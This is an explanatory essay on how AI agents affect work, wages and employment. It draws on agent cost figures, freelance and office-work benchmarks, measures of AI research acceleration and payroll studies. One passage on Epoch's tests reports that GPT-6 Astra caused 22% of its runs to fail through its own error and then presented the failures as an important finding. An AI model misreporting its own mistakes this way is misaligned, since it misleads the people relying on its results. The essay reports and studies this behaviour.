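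When agents do most of a job, the tasks they can't do become more valuable, but the people who do those tasks now aren't guaranteed to keep them. If agents took over nine-tenths of the work of all 61,900 procurement clerks in the United States, many of the clerks would compete for the remaining tenth, which could lower its pay. There may also be too little work left to support many jobs. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Her approval may be essential, but if it takes five minutes, she can approve fixes for dozens of pipelines a day.

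### Why the last tasks may not stay human

All these models describe what happens while some tasks still need people, but they give no reason why an agent could never do those tasks. When such tasks are bottlenecks that slow the gains from AI, their high value gives firms a strong reason to automate them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models this incentive for machines that improve with data. When tasks are complements, firms direct more of their capital towards the tasks with little data, and automation keeps spreading. When tasks substitute easily for one another, capital may instead concentrate in tasks that machines already do well, and automation can stall.

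OpenAI's researchers told the company in interviews that agents have poor research judgment and produce "AI slop", and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, The Rundown AI reports. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are impressions, but they concern the task that people at OpenAI were supposed to keep.

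Firms can also change the work so that nobody has to do the difficult task. The dispute about 20 missing hinges takes the clerk three hours because the warehouse counts by hand and the supplier answers by e-mail. The company could weigh each delivery on a scale that calculates the number of hinges, and sign contracts to pay for the number recorded. Most such disputes would then disappear, even if no agent had learned to settle one. The company could also buy from three large suppliers that accept electronic orders instead of thirty that expect a telephone call. A new company that used agents from the start might set itself up this way and never create the clerk's job.

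Redesigning the process threatens the clerk's job more than any improvement in how agents handle phone calls, because it removes the need for her remaining duties. But redesign is slow, since suppliers have to agree to the new contracts. The company may also lose a cheap supplier that won't take part, and the manager still has to decide what to do when the scale is wrong.

Some boundaries between jobs are already moving. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that the company's lawyers and recruiters now generate, on average, more than 85% of their output tokens in Codex, a product built for programmers. This figure is better evidence of which product they use than of how much work the agent does, since an agent produces far more text than a chatbot for the same request. OpenAI's staff also know the models unusually well and have cheap access to them.

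### Agents' costs against wages

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on the cost of heavy agent use. In October, its median researcher's use of agents would cost $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The clerk earns about $194 a day. The $20,000 a year assumed for her agent comes to $80 a day, a thirtieth of the researcher's figure.

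Use is growing fast. In September, *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (Kelly, 2026) put daily use at around $600 per researcher, and the October figure is four times as high. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, bases that rate on trends fitted to the value of researchers' use. This growth can't last long, because twelve more monthly doublings would bring the median to nearly $10 million per researcher per day.

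Each day, the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. Dividing the median cost by this average gives roughly $53 per agent hour. Mixing a median with an average makes this a rough estimate, but it is more than twice the clerk's hourly wage. An agent may do much more work in an hour than a person, or spend the hour on failed attempts, so the company needs to compare the cost of a finished and checked task to know which is cheaper.

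List prices also differ from what OpenAI pays. The company runs the models on its own computers and doesn't charge its researchers to use them, so they may start agents on experiments that they wouldn't pay $2,400 a day to run. An outside customer would pay that much for the same amount of use, but the use may be worth less.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in return for three months with the best agents, a question that comes closer to measuring the agents' value. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. If we take that answer at face value, a team of ten would accept losing four people, so the other six with agents would have to produce at least as much as all ten without them. Each of the six would need to produce 67% more if all ten had been equally productive, or 33% more if the team could choose whom to lose and those four had contributed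 only a quarter of the output.

The trade doesn't necessarily save an employer money. At October's median, agents for the six people who stay would cost $14,400 a day at list prices. Employing four fewer people offsets that only if each of them costs $3,600 a day, or $900,000 a year, which is true of some AI researchers but not of purchasing clerks.

These hypothetical answers show that respondents highly value a tool they already use, but nobody had to dismiss colleagues or meet a deadline with the remaining team. Over three months, a team can put off training new people and manage without what its former members knew. Losing agents would be disruptive partly because the team has organized its work around them. Many offices might give up a few colleagues rather than lose e-mail for three months, even though e-mail can't do anyone's job.

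The answers also can't be extrapolated from 40% of a team to all of it, because they value agents working with six people who choose the experiments and read the results. If choosing experiments is one of the tasks that multiply, so that doing it badly lowers the value of the others, agents worth four colleagues to a team of ten could be worth almost nothing without those six people.

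## What tests of paid work and employment figures show

OpenAI's researchers could only guess how a smaller team with agents would manage. Other evidence comes from tests that compare agents' work with people's paid work, and from payroll records that show whether employers need fewer people. Neither source covers an agent doing the same job for a year.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent can complete a freelance project at least as well as the professional a client hired. The projects come from 358 freelancers and include floor plans, advertising videos, jewellery designs and web apps, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in 23 fields, with over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and $600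 per project.

Human judges compare the agent's files with the professional's. When Mazeika (2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate, succeeding on 38 of the 240 projects (15.8%). Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized the work, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

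At that success rate, giving every project to an agent would save money only if fees and checking together cost less than about $95 a project (15.8% of $600). This assumes agents do equally well on cheap and expensive projects. A client who knew which projects agents usually complete could delegate only those and afford to spend more on each.

Checking the work takes skill. One client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an agent as the judge, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. At least 65% of the projects the agent accepted must therefore have fallen short.

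The index also gives little evidence that longer tasks are harder for agents. They succeeded about as often on projects that take a professional longer, and if anything slightly more often. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Longer projects may still be harder within each field, and the overall results would hide this if the longest projects happen to be in fields where agents are strong. Even so, an employer can't use a time horizon measured on software to predict which of these projects an agent will complete.

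### Work products from 44 occupations

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests how well agents produce documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar products. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes a person about a working day. Epoch AI says the tasks cover 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in large sectors of the US economy. An expert reads the task and ranks two unlabelled results, one from the model and one from a professional.

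In the first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons. OpenAI also found that models worked about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that this counts only the models' computing time and fees, not the human review that real work still needs.

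A newer ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. These are Elo scores, which mainly show how models compare with one another. Under the standard Elo formula, a nine-point lead means that Opus 5.5 would win about 51% of comparisons with Muse Wonder Full. The scores can't be converted into the share of tasks a model does as well as a professional.

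GDPval gives a model a complete brief and one attempt at each task. In an office, a manager might forget to attach last year's report, or say only after seeing a draft that he wanted the figures by quarter. A model that does well on GDPval can write a good document when it has everything it needs, but the test doesn't measure how well it gets missing instructions or files.

### Regular work at a research group

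Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the same standards as its employees. In an earlier attempt in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he tried to hand over to it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low, so 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, although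 it had many examples to follow.

In November, Hong and colleagues tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The results make agents look slightly less useful than they are, because the test covers only work that agents can't yet do well enough. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try and that Epoch now partly automates.

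### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Source of tasks | Standard | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | At least as good as the professional's work | 2.5% | 15.8% |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | At least as good as the professional's work | 47.6% | 83% (March 2026) |
| Epoch's tasks | Epoch's regular work | Every requirement for an employee | No task passed | 65% of requirements met, but no model up to standard |

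Differences between models explain little of the gap between Remote Labor Index and GDPval results. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, while OpenAI reported that it matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing office files, which models can do by writing text and code. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require an agent to operate graphics programs and to notice when an animation looks wrong.

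Epoch's 65% and GDPval's 83% aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it would need a 93% chance on each. Real requirements aren't independent, but an average score can still be high when almost none of the work is ready to use.

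High scores on the first two tests wouldn't show that an agent can hold a job either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The purchasing clerk's month-end report could be a GDPval task once someone had collected the figures and explained which department mislabels its orders. But the clerk is also the person colleagues ask when a delivery goes missing, and nobody could write a similar brief for that part of the job.

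### Inside AI research

Public records of what agents do are more detailed for AI research than for any other occupation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share was 1% in March, and that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work in August. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

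The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't mean that Claude fills a quarter of the company's research posts. If the work Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could produce 35% more (1/0.74). They could produce much more if Claude also speeds up the work it shares with people, or less if they spend a lot of time supervising. Anthropic's estimate doesn't cover any of these effects.

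Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Five months of growth on a new scale is a weak basis for this forecast, and the last tenth of the work may be much harder to automate than the first.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measures how fast Anthropic's models improve. METR spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving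 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The answer depends on how METR does the calculation. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration in progress. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, in which case progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic wouldn't let it publish could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

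Models could improve twice as fast without any researcher losing their job. An AI company may respond to more productive researchers by trying more ideas, as in the earlier calculation where demand grew with productivity. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

### An experiment with two models

Researchers could measure how much AI helps people by randomly letting only some of them use it, but this has become difficult. In an experiment with data from early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second experiment didn't give reliable results. Many programmers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. If those who gain most from AI refuse,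 the experiment will underestimate AI's effect. It was also hard to measure the time spent on each task when people ran several agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

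This study compares two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also can't show whether the agents needed the people. METR could test that by adding a third group of agents working alone, with the same computers and budget. If they did as well as the mixed teams, an employer could leave this task to agents, though someone would still have to decide which script was worth speeding up.

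### Young workers in exposed jobs

If employers were replacing people with AI on a large scale, payroll records should show it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to young workers in less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. Young software developers were among the worst affected. Their employment was almost 20% below its peak by July 2025.

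The US central bank also began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive to fund new projects. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Advertisements for software jobs were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers at the same company in the same month. Suppose a company employs 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones, and two years later it has 85 and 98. Higher interest rates and a general hiring freeze should affect both groups, so the researchers compare the two. Here, 85/98 is about 0.87, a relative fall of 13% in the exposed jobs. Their result also held when they left out technology companies, where over-hiring was worst.

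This comparison fails if the other cause affects jobs exposed to AI more than the rest. Higher interest rates might lead a company to cancel software projects but keep its shop assistants. A reorganisation might move only junior office work abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how suitable each occupation was for AI rather than whether each employer used it, so some of the lost jobs may have been at companies that had barely adopted it.

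In October 2025, economists at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked at the whole US labour market and found no clear disruption. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of technological change, and the shift had begun before ChatGPT. This is compatible with the payroll study, because a fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in a few occupations would hardly change the overall mix.

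In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use by about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved some time, but the researchers ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than about 1%. Danish employers may adjust more slowly than American ones, and the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots to help with single tasks.

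In a 2026 study for Anthropic, *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory used the official US household survey. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Both can be true because a company that stops hiring juniors doesn't lay anyone off, and the graduates it would have hired may take other jobs or stay at university. The survey covers only about 60,000 households a month, so it includes few young people in any one occupation.

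### Employers that said AI replaced staff

Some employers have attributed job losses to AI. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it also kept the assistant.

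In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs, and told the 45 employees they could keep them.

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had helped the company reduce its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of those people to other departments, so the change eliminated fewer than 4,000 jobs across the company. Salesforce sells the kind of agent Benioff was praising, and Klarna was preparing to list its shares in New York, so both companies had reasons to make their AI sound effective.

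None of the three published enough data to show whether it got the same work done at no greater total cost. That would require figures on how many problems each solved before and after the change, how many customers gave up, and how much time the remaining staff spent on cases the software couldn't handle. Klarna released its first figures after only one month, too early to show whether customers would stay.

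### Long-running agents or AI in general?

None of this evidence separates the effect of long-running agents from that of AI in general. The customer-service systems handled huge numbers of short conversations, much like the agent that copies a month's worth of delivery notes. A company can cut many jobs with such systems even if no agent works on a single problem for a week.

The payroll study's data end in July 2025, before agents could do much long work. The best time horizon METR had measured by August 2025 was about two hours and 17 minutes. If AI caused the fall in young workers' employment, it did so mostly by helping with short tasks or by leading employers to hold off hiring because of what they expected it to do later.

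Researchers could isolate the effect of long-running agents by following companies that give agents whole roles at different times and comparing them with similar companies that haven't done so yet. They would have to count the hours that managers and colleagues spend on each role as well as the number of people on the payroll. If the kitchen-equipment company let its purchasing clerk go, payroll records would show one fewer clerk whether an agent had taken over her work or her manager was doing it in the evenings.
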